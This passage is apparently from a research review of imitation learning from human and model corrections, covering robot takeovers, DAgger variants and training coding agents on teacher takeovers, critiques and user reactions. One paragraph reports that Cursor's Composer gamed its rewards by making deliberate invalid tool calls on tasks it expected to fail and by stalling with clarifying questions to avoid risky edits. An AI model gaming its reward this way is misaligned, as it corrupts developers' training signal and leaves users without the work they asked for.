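Foster and colleagues' proof depends on the learner choosing exactly the same action as the teacher. That is possible when the options are words or buttons, but a robot joint can turn by any amount, so even an action very close to the teacher's counts as different.

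*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that small errors can grow exponentially when a learner acts for itself, even in stable systems. In these systems, the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially fast, both with the teacher in control and with no control at all. The teacher's policy is smooth and has no randomness. The learner must work from demonstrations alone, without being told how the system responds to actions. Its policy must be smooth, depend only on the current state and add the same random noise everywhere. For some of these tasks, a learner can reach an average error of about ε on the teacher's states, but its error when acting for itself over H steps is at least a constant times 1.05ᴴ · ε, up to a cap. The factor 1.05ᴴ is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200.

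The proof uses two possible systems that cannot be distinguished from the demonstrations. Each has its own teacher, whose actions keep that system stable but would destabilize the other. A learner that imitates well enough must therefore destabilize one of them. If the system can be unstable without control, errors grow exponentially for any method that learns from demonstrations alone, however complex its policy.

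These worst cases do not mean that every robot behaves this way. Foster and colleagues saw no harm from longer tasks in Walker2d, which also has continuous actions. Simchowitz and colleagues themselves show that behaviour cloning works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the teacher's usual path. They also found in simulation that more complex policies could avoid much of the growth in error. One technique is action chunking, in which the policy chooses several actions at once and carries them out before looking at the state again.

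Their theorems do not show that interaction is the solution to compounding errors, and Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that it is often unnecessary. If the system is stable without control, long enough action chunks keep the learner's error within a constant factor of its training error, however long the task. Many robot arms meet this condition because a low-level controller steadily moves the arm to whatever position the policy outputs.

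For less stable systems, Zhang and colleagues add small random disturbances to the teacher's actions in some demonstrations, so that the recordings include the teacher's responses when the system is pushed slightly off course. Each label is the teacher's intended action, not the disturbed one. The theory behind this method assumes smooth dynamics and a teacher who can recover from small disturbances. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, large enough disturbances worked about as well as more elaborate methods with repeated rounds of teaching. On a simulated humanoid, they were more reliable than DAgger, which sometimes did poorly because its early policies were so bad.

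So corrections are not the only way to show a learner how to recover. Random disturbances also teach it to handle small deviations from the teacher's path, but corrections address the mistakes it actually makes, which may be very different, such as picking up two boxes instead of one.

### From relabelling to takeovers

DAgger's relabelling is easy when the teacher is a program but much harder when it is a person. The robot in Hu and colleagues' experiments receives 60 commands a second, so relabelling one minute of movement by hand would take 3,600 labels. People also struggle to say afterwards what they would have done, and Li and Zhang note that such labels can be inconsistent.

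HG-DAgger, published in 2019, replaced the labels with takeovers, and the learner trains on the actions recorded while the person is in control. The name stands for human-gated DAgger, because the person decides when to step in. In other variants, the robot signals for help. Takeovers let people control the robot and see the effect of each movement, which they are good at.

Takeovers also change which states the learner is taught about. The robot's mistake determines where a takeover begins, but the person's actions determine which states follow. Stretches without intervention produce no labels. DAgger's guarantee depends on advice throughout the learner's own runs, so it does not carry over directly.

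### Teaching the robot to go back and try again

In an ordinary takeover, people tend to push the task forward from wherever the robot got stuck. In RaC, a method by Hu and colleagues, the person must first return the robot to a familiar state (the recovery) and then complete the current part of the task from there (the correction). The attempt then ends, even if later parts remain. If it continued, the learner would face those parts in states that the person had helped to create, which may differ from the ones it reaches on its own.

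Recoveries can undo progress, so a method that copies only the best actions would avoid them. Hu and colleagues expect recoveries to be easier to learn than corrections because they need less precision. A robot hanging up a shirt can start from many positions above the table, but it must get the collar onto the hanger almost exactly right. Once a robot can get back to a good starting position, it can retry. If each attempt has a 60% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is about 94%.

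In the experiments, people controlled a two-armed robot with virtual-reality controllers, pressing a button to take over and releasing it to hand back control. A heat map on the camera image showed them which gripper positions had been common in the original demonstrations. The three physical tasks were hanging a shirt, sealing a container with an airtight lid, and packing a burger into a takeaway box.

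With five hours of data, the robot hung the shirt in 78.3% of 60 trials. Two other groups had reported 75% with about 89 hours of demonstrations and roughly 64% with 116 hours. This suggests that RaC needs less than a tenth as much data, but the groups used different robots and models. In Hu and colleagues' comparison on the same robot, RaC was at least twice as efficient as collecting more full demonstrations. It also consistently beat their version of HG-DAgger.

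Tests in a simulated assembly task help explain the difference. Without the instruction to recover first, the data contained three times as many correction frames as recovery frames, and ten times as many in later rounds. With the instruction, the data contained at most twice as many. Ending the attempt after each takeover also produced better policies than letting it continue, as the argument about later states predicts.

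Hu and colleagues found that policies that recovered more often also succeeded more often. This is weaker evidence that the recoveries caused the success, because those policies came from later rounds and had also trained on more data.

### Small corrections while the robot keeps moving

Taking control of a robot can itself disturb it. If the robot is pressing a book against a shelf when a person takes over, the person is unlikely to match its force straight away, so the recording includes an unintended jolt. *Compliant Residual DAgger* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by leaving the robot's policy running. The person gently pushes a handle on the arm, and the robot adds that push to its own movement. The person can feel how the policy is moving the arm and would find it difficult to push it far off its usual path by accident. Unlike RaC, this method does not ask people to demonstrate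 separate recoveries.

A small second network learns from these pushes how to adjust the original policy's movements. It also trains on stretches without a push, as examples where no adjustment is needed. The network receives readings from a force sensor, which the original policy did not have.

Xu and colleagues first trained policies on 150 demonstrations of each of two tasks, then collected 50 episodes with corrections. In 20 trials per task, success at flipping books upright on a shelf rose from 40% to 100%, and success at fitting a belt around two pulleys rose from 20% to 70%. When the same kind of network learned from takeovers instead, success was 45 percentage points lower on the books and 30 points lower on the belt. That network sometimes made large, jerky movements, such as pulling the fingers away before a book could stand.

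Some of the improvement came from the force sensor, not the corrections alone. The full method beat the best version without force information by 45 points on the books and 20 on the belt. The headline results also come from two designs, because Xu and colleagues reported whichever worked better for each task. A network given the original policy's planned action as input scored 100% on the books but only 25% on the belt. Without that input, it scored 75% on the books and 70% on the belt. Both designs improved on the original policies.

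How the developers used the corrections mattered as much as how they collected them. Retraining the original policy on the demonstrations and corrections together barely changed its success rate, probably because the demonstrations far outnumbered the corrections. Training it further on the corrections alone lowered its success rate by an average of 30 points on the books and 15 on the belt.

Xu and colleagues also tried updating the small network several times during data collection, which is closer to DAgger's original procedure. Training became unstable, and people had to make larger and larger corrections. The final policy failed every trial at flipping books because it inserted the robot's fingers too high. Another network succeeded every time after being trained once on the same amount of data, all collected while only the original policy was running.

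## Training language-model agents on corrected steps

A language-model agent's mistakes can still affect its actions after a person corrects them, because its state is the whole history of the task. If a coding agent spends five turns in the wrong file and then closes it, the project is unchanged, but those five turns remain in the model's input for every later action. In contrast, when a person pushes a drifting robot arm back onto its usual path, the drift no longer affects what the robot does next.

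*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured how far learners drift from their teacher in this way. The learners were two open models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, already trained on recorded runs by the teacher, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All three models worked on ten bug-fixing tasks, and a separate model converted the history at each turn into a list of 4,096 numbers representing its content. The distance between the learners' histories and the teacher's dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising more slowly. Different samples of the teacher's own runs stayed close together, so the drift was not just the natural spread of long tasks. Lauffer points out in *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections* that the larger learner drifted about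 as far as the smaller one.

This measure doesn't separate mistakes from harmless differences in approach. But both lead to histories that are missing from the training data when a learner is trained only on the teacher's runs.

### One takeover per run

DAgger would have the teacher choose a single action in each of these unfamiliar states. Lauffer gives two reasons this is awkward for coding agents. Developers usually check an agent's work by running tests on the finished code, and they can't test one isolated action that way. Querying the teacher at every turn also takes a lot of computation, because the teacher has to reprocess a long history each time.

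Lauffer and colleagues instead let the teacher take over once and finish the task:

1. The learner works on the task up to a random turn between 0 and 30.
2. The teacher takes over with the full history, converted to the format it normally uses. Nobody tells it that another model took the earlier steps.
3. The teacher completes the task, and automatic tests check the code.
4. The developers discard runs that failed the tests, ended before the takeover or contained obvious loops.
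5. The learner trains to reproduce the teacher's turns. Its own turns remain in the history as context, but it does not train to repeat them.

In one of these runs, the task was to fix yamllint, a tool for checking configuration files that failed to accept a list of files to skip. The learner spent 29 turns reading the same few files in small pieces and never found the cause. The teacher read two more passages, saw that the code accepted only a single string where the user had supplied a list, and fixed it. This run gives the learner an example of what to do after 29 wasted turns, a situation the teacher would rarely reach in its own runs.

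The main benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from GitHub. An agent solves a problem if its changes to the code pass the project's tests. The 32B learner's teacher was Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Training data for the 32B learner | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None beyond its starting point | 31.2% |
| 3,000 full teacher runs | 36.0% |
| 961 runs with a takeover and 961 full teacher runs | 39.0% |
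| 961 runs with a takeover and 2,000 full teacher runs | 40.0% |

A model trained on a mixture of 961 runs of each kind solved 23 more problems than one trained on 2,000 full teacher runs. A mixture also worked better than takeovers alone in early experiments, similar to what Li and Zhang found for simulated robots. With a 32B open model as its teacher, the 7B learner improved from 13.3% to 17% on a related benchmark, SWE-bench Lite.

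Training on later takeovers seemed to work slightly better. Takeovers from turns 16 to 30 gave 32.6%, compared with 31% for turns 0 to 6, a difference of only eight problems. As with takeovers on robots, DAgger's guarantee does not carry over. The learner also changes as it trains, so the recorded openings gradually stop matching its mistakes. Lauffer and colleagues suggest, but did not try, collecting new takeovers after each round of training.

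### The learner's own steps in successful runs

When the 32B learner also trained on its own turns from successful runs, its success rate fell from 40.0% to 31.8%, only slightly above its starting rate. Training on successful runs that it had completed alone also made it much worse. For the 7B learner, including its own turns made no difference.

A run that passes its tests can still contain many useless steps, because some tasks are so easy that an agent can solve them even after getting stuck in a loop. Lauffer and colleagues therefore removed any run in which the agent repeated an identical action three times in a row or issued at least 20 file-reading commands in a row. Such runs made up only 3.6% of the 32B learner's data, but keeping them lowered its success rate from 40.0% to 36.4%. They made up 8.5% of the 7B learner's data, and keeping them lowered its success rate from 17% to 11%.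 Loops have such a large effect because one run can contain dozens of nearly identical actions, and the model trains on every one.

The learner also seems to have kept its earlier behavior when it trained on its own steps. GPT-5 classified the failed solutions by cause and attributed 47% of them to ignored instructions. The figure was 41% before training and 24% for the best model, which had trained only on the teacher's steps.

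### Teacher and learner alternate

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, stay closer to the original algorithm. Their teacher labels every turn, including those on which the learner acts:

1. At each turn, the teacher reads the history and writes the action it would take.
2. With probability β, the agent carries out the teacher's action. Otherwise, it carries out an action chosen by the learner.
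3. The action and its result become part of the history, and the next turn begins.
4. After a round of 512 runs, the developers discard those that did not produce a valid code change. The learner trains on the rest, and the next round begins.

Training uses the same log loss as behaviour cloning. The target is always the teacher's action, even when the learner's went ahead.

The value of β was 1 in the first round, 0.8 in the second and 0.6 in the last three, so the teacher took at least 60% of turns on average in every round. At β = 0.6, the learner has about a 1% chance (0.4⁵) of taking any given five turns in a row. The histories therefore contain many isolated learner actions but almost no long runs of them like the 29 wasted turns on yamllint.

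Li and colleagues also tested a version in which the learner acts for up to 40 turns and then the teacher finishes. This resembles Lauffer and colleagues' method, except that the learner also trains on what the teacher would have done during the learner's turns.

The learners were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was Qwen3-Coder, an open model with 30 billion. Training used 2,338 tasks from SWE-Gym, another collection of real software problems. The results below cover the 466 SWE-bench Verified problems that ran on the researchers' system.

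| Training method | 4B learner | 8B learner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning from test results | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Imitating successful teacher runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Learner starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Teacher and learner alternate | 27.3% | 29.8% |

In on-policy distillation, the learner completes every run alone, and the teacher scores each token by how likely the teacher would have been to write it. Alternating turns beat this method by 3.9 points at 4B and 3.6 points at 8B, or about 18 and 17 problems. On 100 tasks held out from SWE-Gym, the lead was one task at 4B and three at 8B. The advantage is consistent but modest. The reinforcement-learning result is weak evidence against reinforcement learning, because training used only 293 tasks.

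Li and colleagues think distillation starts poorly because a weak learner working alone soon goes wrong, so much of the teacher's effort goes to runs that are already failing. After about 3,000 training samples, the 4B learner solved 20% of a 100-problem subset with alternating turns and 13% with distillation.

Plain imitation started better, but with more data it peaked at 20% on the same subset and then slipped to 19%, while alternating turns reached 26%. The researchers also measured how differently the learner and teacher would continue from states the learner had reached, with a score of zero meaning complete agreement. This score fell from 0.27 to 0.10 with imitation and then rose to 0.126, but with alternating turns it stayed near 0.10 after the initial drop, as expected if covariate shift was causing the imitator's problems.

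Full runs may not be the best use of a teacher's time. In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way*, Ye, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had the teacher continue for only a few steps from states the learner had reached, without checking whether the task succeeded. With the same amount of supervision, this method beat imitating full teacher runs on three benchmarks. On one of them, the question-answering benchmark HotpotQA, it also matched or beat full completions filtered for success. Li and Zhang's Stagger algorithm likewise spreads its labels over many runs.

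### Adding a critique

A corrected action, like an edit to an email, comes without its reason. CAFT, short for Critique-Augmented Agentic Fine-Tuning, adds one. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Corrected Actions*, describe the procedure:

1. The learner attempts each task alone.
2. The teacher reviews every turn. If a turn was wrong, it writes a one-sentence critique and the action the learner should have taken.
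3. For each wrong turn, the training example contains the history, the mistake and a fixed message saying that a coach has flagged it. The learner trains to write the critique and then the corrected action.
4. For each correct turn, the learner trains to repeat its own action, but these examples count only a tenth as much.

The agent never carries out the corrected actions, so the teacher's advice doesn't change the rest of the run. The coach's messages appear only during training.

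The teacher also has information that the learner lacks. In an airline task, for example, it can see what the customer really wants, the correct booking changes and the success criteria. It writes the critique as if it were the learner, for example "I cancelled the booking without asking for the required confirmation".

Zeng and colleagues tested CAFT on two benchmarks. In τ²-Bench, agents help simulated airline and retail customers while following a written company policy. In WebShop, they search a simulated online shop and buy a product that fits a request. Gemma 4 31B was the teacher throughout and also one of the four learners. For the results in the table, each learner saw its own mistake and the coach's message, then trained on the corrected action, the critique or both.

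| Benchmark | Learner | Before training | Corrected action | Critique | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | Gemma 4 E2B | 24.5% | 37.0% | 42.6% | 46.6% |
| τ²-Bench | Gemma 4 E4B | 42.4% | 49.3% | 53.2% | 52.1% |
| τ²-Bench | Gemma 4 31B | 65.1% | 67.0% | 69.4% | 69.4% |
| τ²-Bench | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 47.8% | 57.6% | 59.3% | 60.3% |
| WebShop | Gemma 4 E2B | 43.1% | 55.9% | 60.3% | 65.3% |
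| WebShop | Gemma 4 E4B | 42.1% | 58.0% | 59.5% | 62.6% |
| WebShop | Gemma 4 31B | 53.1% | 57.9% | 60.4% | 61.0% |
| WebShop | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 24.3% | 37.1% | 54.8% | 58.9% |

Training on critiques alone produced higher scores than training on corrected actions alone in all eight cases, by an average of 5.0 points. Without Nemotron's result on WebShop, the average is 3.1 points. The full method also scored an average of 8.4 points higher than the more usual approach, which removes the mistake from the history and trains on the corrected action.

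Surprisingly, a learner can act better after training only to explain its mistakes. Critiques may help because they often state a general rule, such as asking for confirmation before a cancellation, whereas the corrected action fits only one booking. The experiments don't test this explanation. Many critiques also imply the right action, so training on critiques overlaps with training on corrected actions.

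*The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) found a similar benefit on reasoning problems without an agent. A model that learned from step-by-step critiques of its own reasoning scored 5.3 points higher than one that learned from reference solutions, and 16.1 points higher than one that learned only whether its answers were right.

The quality of CAFT's critiques depended mostly on what the teacher knew about the task. Removing the teacher's extra information lowered the three smaller learners' success on τ²-Bench by an average of 7.5 points, while replacing its detailed instructions with minimal ones lowered it by only 2.7. The two smaller Gemma models learned less from the full method when the teacher lacked the extra information than from corrected actions alone when the teacher had it.

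Gemma 4 31B even improved by learning from its own critiques, gaining 4.3 points on τ²-Bench and 7.9 on WebShop. A useful critic therefore doesn't have to be a more capable model if it has more information about the task. This is encouraging for human correction, because the person who set the task usually knows what she wants even if she couldn't do the work herself.

Training on full teacher runs gave mixed results. On WebShop, imitating these runs lowered the three smaller learners' scores to between 15% and 19%, well below their starting points, because the learners kept searching until they ran out of turns without buying anything. On τ²-Bench, imitation did slightly better than CAFT for the two smaller Gemma models, and combining the two methods did better still. For Nemotron, CAFT alone was best.

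Training on the learner's own correct turns helped here, unlike in Lauffer and colleagues' experiments. Leaving them out lowered Nemotron's τ²-Bench score by 7.1 points, but giving them half weight instead of a tenth also lowered it by 5.6 points. An important difference is that CAFT's teacher had approved each turn separately, whereas a passing test shows only that the end result was correct.

### Model teachers and human teachers

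The models trained in these experiments are small and much less capable than current frontier models. The largest has 32 billion parameters, and the strongest teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, dates from February 2025. Frontier models make different mistakes and may benefit less from the same training. They also have no stronger model to learn from, so their teachers would have to be people or models with extra information about the task.

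The main limit on using people as teachers in these methods is the number of labels required. Li and colleagues collected 2,560 runs. If a run averaged 30 turns, their teacher labelled about 77,000 turns. At one minute per turn, a developer would need almost 1,300 hours, and a minute is probably too little to read a long history and decide on the next action. CAFT's teacher likewise reviews every turn of 16 runs per task.

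A single takeover requires less of a person, and Lauffer and colleagues suggest that human experts could provide such takeovers. Zeng and colleagues propose that CAFT could learn from what users write to agents in everyday use. Neither group tested its proposal.

### Training on what users write

Corrections from everyday use avoid this labelling cost. Baumann and colleagues suggest using their collection of real coding sessions to train simulated users, which developers could use to test agents. Other groups have begun to train models directly on users' reactions.

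Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, did this with ordinary chat. Let x be the conversation so far, y the model's reply and o the user's next message. The method compares how likely the model finds each token of its reply with and without knowledge of that message:

Aᵢ = log π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) − log π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens)

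Training makes token yᵢ more likely if Aᵢ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a user asks for a yes-or-no answer on whether water is wet, the model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that she wanted only yes or no. With the complaint in its prompt, the model assigns the extra words a lower probability, so training discourages them. Nobody has to label the reply or write a better one.

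The researchers trained on 14,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats. Qwen3-8B improved by 0.8 to 2.6 points on all five measures. Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval, a test of chat replies, but lost 1.2 points on hard maths and coding questions. The replies in WildChat came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so the users were complaining about those models' mistakes rather than Qwen3's. The users were also responding to single replies, whereas a complaint to a coding agent may follow dozens of actions.

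*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to agents that use tools. After each action, a judge model reads what came next, such as a user's message or an error report, and scores the action as good, bad or neutral. If this feedback also explains what to do differently, as in "you should have checked the file first", the judge turns it into a short hint. The system adds the hint to the prompt and compares token probabilities, much as Kleine Buening and colleagues do.

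A language model simulated the three users in the main experiment, each with a simple preference. One wanted homework answers without signs of AI writing, such as bold text; another wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens; and the third wanted a warm tone. The measure was the number of sessions until the agent's first reply met the preference three times in a row. When the users shared one agent, training on both scores and hints took about 10 sessions. Training on scores alone took 14. Training on hints alone took 30, since many messages contained no usable hint. Two systems that stored notes about each user took about 15. With a separate agent for each user, the combined training took 15, about the same as storing notes.

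Simulated users may also correct agents differently than real users do. *TellOnce* (2026), which gives coding agents a memory of past corrections, compared its simulated user with five real researchers on 790 judgments. The simulator objected in 95% of the cases where the researchers wanted a correction, but its feedback expressed the preference they had in mind only 67% of the time.

The company behind the coding tool Cursor trained its models on real users' responses. It began with Tab, a model that suggests short pieces of code for a programmer to accept or ignore. Cursor reported that after training on these choices, a new version made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. The company then applied the approach to Composer, its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the system turns users' responses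 into rewards, retrains the model and releases a new version as often as every five hours. In a comparison on live users, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%.

These gains are small, but they come from real people using a real agent. A reward records only how well an action was received, so it loses any explanation the user may have given of what to do instead. According to pueding's *Cursor Composer 2.5*, a later version of the model was trained on short written hints placed at particular points in a long run.

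Composer also found ways to avoid bad rewards. Cursor at first discarded runs with invalid tool calls, and the model learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it would probably fail. It later asked clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues corrected the rewards in both cases.

Most users responded to Composer's edits within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect users to give feedback on longer tasks only every few hours, when they return to a finished result. That feedback may show more clearly whether the result is good, but it covers hundreds of actions at once, and the user may not mention the one that went wrong.

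## Deciding which steps a correction blames

A person seldom takes over at the moment a robot or agent goes wrong, because she has to notice the mistake first, and its effects may take several steps to appear. In the database example, the agent chose the migration at step 9 and the developer stopped it at step 14. A learner training on such an interruption has to identify which earlier step caused it.

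Suppose a robot makes a mistake at step 5 and a person takes over at step 8. A simple rule gives the robot a penalty of 1 for step 7, the last step before the takeover. Reinforcement learning then spreads the penalty backwards, because it evaluates each action by the rewards and penalties that follow it, with later ones counting for less. With a discount of 0.9 per step, the penalty is 1 for step 7, 0.9² = 0.81 for step 5 and 0.9⁵ = 0.59 for step 2, although the robot did nothing wrong at step 2. Within a single run, the penalty depends only on how long before the takeover a step came, so it can't show which step was the mistake.

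Comparing many runs can show which step led to a correction. Suppose a robot makes the same mistake in half of its runs. The person always takes over at step 8 after the mistake and never otherwise, and by step 7 the robot can no longer prevent the takeover.

| Step | Average charge for the robot's action | Average charge for a different action | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (harmless) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
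| 5 (the mistake) | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 7 (too late to matter) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both actions at step 2 leave the robot with an even chance of making the mistake later, so each has an expected penalty of half of 0.59. Only the choice of action at step 5 changes the result. A closely related quantity, the advantage, measures how much better an action turns out than the policy's average from the same state.

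These comparisons require many runs through similar states, which takes a lot of time if a person has to watch them all. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to assign blame with fewer runs.

### Penalizing or dropping the steps before a takeover

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses the simple rule almost unchanged. The step before each takeover gets a reward of −1 and every other step gets 0, so the robot learns to avoid takeovers. It needs no other reward and doesn't have to copy what the person did. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. Copying the driver would teach the car to brake hard at the last moment instead of avoiding the situation.

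In most of the RLIF experiments, the teacher was a program that used one policy to act and a separate estimate of each action's value to decide when to take over. When the estimated value of the teacher's action exceeded that of the robot's by more than δ, the teacher took over about 95% of the time. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, one teacher scored only about 20 on a scale where 100 is expert level. The robot it taught scored 103 with RLIF and 12 with HG-DAgger, which copies the teacher's actions. With an excellent teacher, RLIF lost this advantage, scoring 109 while the best version of HG-DAgger scored 113.

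The poor teacher's pupil did well because the takeovers came at informative times. When the same teacher took over at random, RLIF scored only 19. It also did worse when the teacher's value estimate was less accurate.

The theory gives the same picture. Let V\* be the best achievable reward, V the learner's reward, V_act the reward the teacher would earn by acting, and V_judge the reward of the policy that the teacher uses as a standard. Then

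V\* − V ≤ min(V\* − V_judge, V\* − V_act) + δε / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount and ε measures how often the learner departs from the teacher's two policies. The corresponding bound for DAgger contains V_act but not V_judge. With RLIF, a robot can therefore outperform its teacher if the teacher judges better than she acts, as many passengers do.

However, this analysis assumes that the teacher reacts to the robot's current action, with no delay between the mistake and the takeover. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) found that people tend to step in only after progress has stalled for a while. When four people supervised simulated robots, RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 to 12,000 steps allowed. But in Luo and colleagues' own test with a real person, a robot arm using RLIF learned to fit a peg into a tight hole in 20 minutes and then succeeded every time.

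Two older imitation methods don't try to find the mistake. Intervention-weighted regression (2020) trains on both the robot's actions and the person's, and gives the rarer human actions more weight. Sirius (2023) gives little or no weight to what the robot did shortly before a takeover, but it is hard to decide how many steps to drop. In the worked case, dropping only steps 6 and 7 would leave the mistake at step 5 in the training data for the robot to copy, while dropping the last seven steps would also discard good actions. Even if the method drops the right step, the robot never learns that the action was wrong.

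### Carrying a correction forward

Another approach shortens the delay by showing the person where the robot is heading. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) does this for a simulated car. Once a second, a program predicts the next ten steps, assuming the car keeps repeating its current action, and draws the path on the screen. If the path leads to a crash, the person can take over before the car gets there.

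The same prediction provides extra training data. Let a_n be the action the car proposed and a_h the person's correction. The method assumes that the person would still prefer a_h to a_n in each of the first L predicted states, s₁ to s_L. For each of these states, training reduces

−log σ(β[log π(a_h | sᵢ) − log π(a_n | sᵢ)])

where σ is the logistic function from the section on edited drafts and β is a constant, here 0.1. The car also learns to imitate the person's recorded actions in the usual way. A single takeover thus provides lessons for states that the car was about to enter but never did.

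If L is small, the data may leave out dangerous states that the car will reach when it drives alone, but if L is large, the person's correction may no longer suit the predicted state. For example, a sharp left turn that avoids a truck now may be wrong half a second later. In Cai and colleagues' bound, the learner's shortfall grows with √(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist, where ε is the training error. The term δ_dist measures the mismatch between the states in the data and those the car visits, and it falls as L increases. δ_pref, which rises with L, measures how poorly the corrections fit the predicted states. In the driving tests, an L of four steps (0.4 seconds) worked best.

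With a real person as the teacher, the car completed 76% of test drives after 10,000 training steps, compared with 46% for the best rival method. The person drove for 2,900 of those steps, while the interactive rival methods required 3,200 to 6,900 steps of human driving.

Further tests used a trained network as the teacher to find which parts of the method mattered. The full method succeeded on 81% of drives. Imitating the teacher's recorded actions without any predictions gave 42%, and treating a_h as the correct action in the predicted states gave 36%. Replacing the rejected action a_n with a random one gave 38%. So the benefit came from contrasting the car's intended action with the teacher's, not just from having data on more states.

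Cai and colleagues tested the method only in simulation. It also assumes that the action under way when a person takes over is the one at fault. If a person takes over at step 8 because of a mistake at step 5, the method assigns the fault to the action proposed at step 8 and the states that would have followed. The display makes such delays less likely, but only when the danger shows up within a second. The display would not help with the migration, where the harm came several steps after the choice.

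### Rewarding the rescue without rewarding the mistake

Q-OIL gives a bonus for the steps the person takes during a takeover instead of penalizing the steps before it. People's corrections are often not the best available, so the bonus encourages the robot to explore what the person did without forcing it to copy every movement.

A bonus is risky because it also spreads backwards to earlier steps. Suppose the robot makes a mistake at step 5, the person takes over from step 8 to step 12, and each of those five steps earns a bonus of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the bonuses are worth 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + … + 0.9⁷, or almost 3, at step 5. The robot would learn that the mistake was an excellent action because it led the person to take over.

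Teegavarapu and colleagues prevent this by training two critics, which are networks that estimate how much reward will follow an action. The task critic learns only from the task's own reward r, such as 1 for a pen that lands in the bowl. The optimistic critic adds the bonus b for steps under human control, but takes its estimate of the future from the task critic:

Q_task(s, a) → r + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

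Q_opt(s, a) → r + b + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

Here, s′ is the next state, a′ is the policy's action there, and the arrow means that training moves the left side towards the right. The policy then learns to choose actions with high Q_opt values and, to a lesser extent, to imitate the person. At step 8, the bonus raises Q_opt. Step 7 has no bonus, and its estimate of what comes next is from a critic trained without bonuses, so the bonus at step 8 doesn't raise Q_opt there or for the mistake at step 5.

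To show the effect, the researchers trained a simple learner to cross a 20 × 20 grid with help from an imperfect teacher. With one critic, the bonus spread to every square the learner had visited, and the learner got stuck. With two critics, the estimated values rose steadily towards the goal, and the learner reached it. In simulated robot tasks, success with two critics stayed about the same for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, but success with one critic fell as the bonus grew.

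Setting the bonus to zero leaves ordinary reinforcement learning plus imitation of the person, so comparing the two versions shows what the bonus adds. When a two-armed robot had to put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket, the version with the bonus succeeded in 50% of 30 trials and the version without it never did. When the robot had to pour coffee beans from a test tube, the success rates were 70% with the bonus and 30% without it, but from only ten trials each. The bonus also reduced the number of times the person took over during training on the backpack task, from 36 to 17.

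RLIF and Q-OIL have good reason to treat the earlier steps differently. A penalty for a takeover should flow back to those steps, because the cause lies somewhere among them, but a reward for the rescue should not. Q-OIL still has to find the mistake, and it uses the task reward to do so. Unlike RLIF, it therefore needs a reliable signal of success.

### Corrected steps in robot foundation models

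Large robot models combine both kinds of information. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto et al., 2025) describes how the robotics company Physical Intelligence trains a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The robot practises a task, sometimes alone and sometimes with a person who can take over. A value network then learns from all the attempts to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failure.

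The change in this prediction shows how good each step was. Suppose the network predicts 20 remaining steps just before step 5 and 35 just after it. The step took one unit of time and raised the predicted number of remaining steps by 15, so its advantage is −1 − 35 + 20 = −16. If the prediction went from 23 to 22 at step 2, that step's advantage is zero. The network can make these distinctions because it has learned from many other runs, which the comparison in the table requires.

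The robot's own steps get the label "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", depending on whether the value network's estimate exceeds a threshold. The label becomes part of the model's text input, so the model learns what both good and bad actions look like. When the robot works alone, the developers set the label to positive. Steps a person took always get the positive label, regardless of the estimate. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) uses the same rule for a humanoid robot that works in shops.

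Amin and colleagues justify the rule by assuming that experts always provide good corrections, a strong assumption that Q-OIL's findings about real takeovers contradict. They also accept that corrections alone are not enough, because taking over disrupts the task, varies in quality, and does little for finer matters such as speed. In their tests, the full method more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour for making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Those gains come from the whole method, so they are only weak evidence about the rule for corrected steps.

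A milder version of the problem that Q-OIL's two critics solve occurs when a person always rescues the robot after a certain mistake. The run still ends in success, so the value network learns that the mistake only makes the run take longer. Attempts without a person present should counteract this, because the same mistake can then end in failure.

### Steps that nobody corrected

In most runs, the robot acts uncorrected for much longer than the person controls it. Spencer and colleagues (2022) took a lack of intervention to mean that the robot's behaviour was good enough, though not necessarily the best. Their method, Expert Intervention Learning, turns this into limits on the learner's value estimates. Actions the person let pass must score above a threshold, and those just before a takeover must score below it. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) also uses both takeovers and their absence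 as information about the robot's actions, by modelling when a person would intervene.

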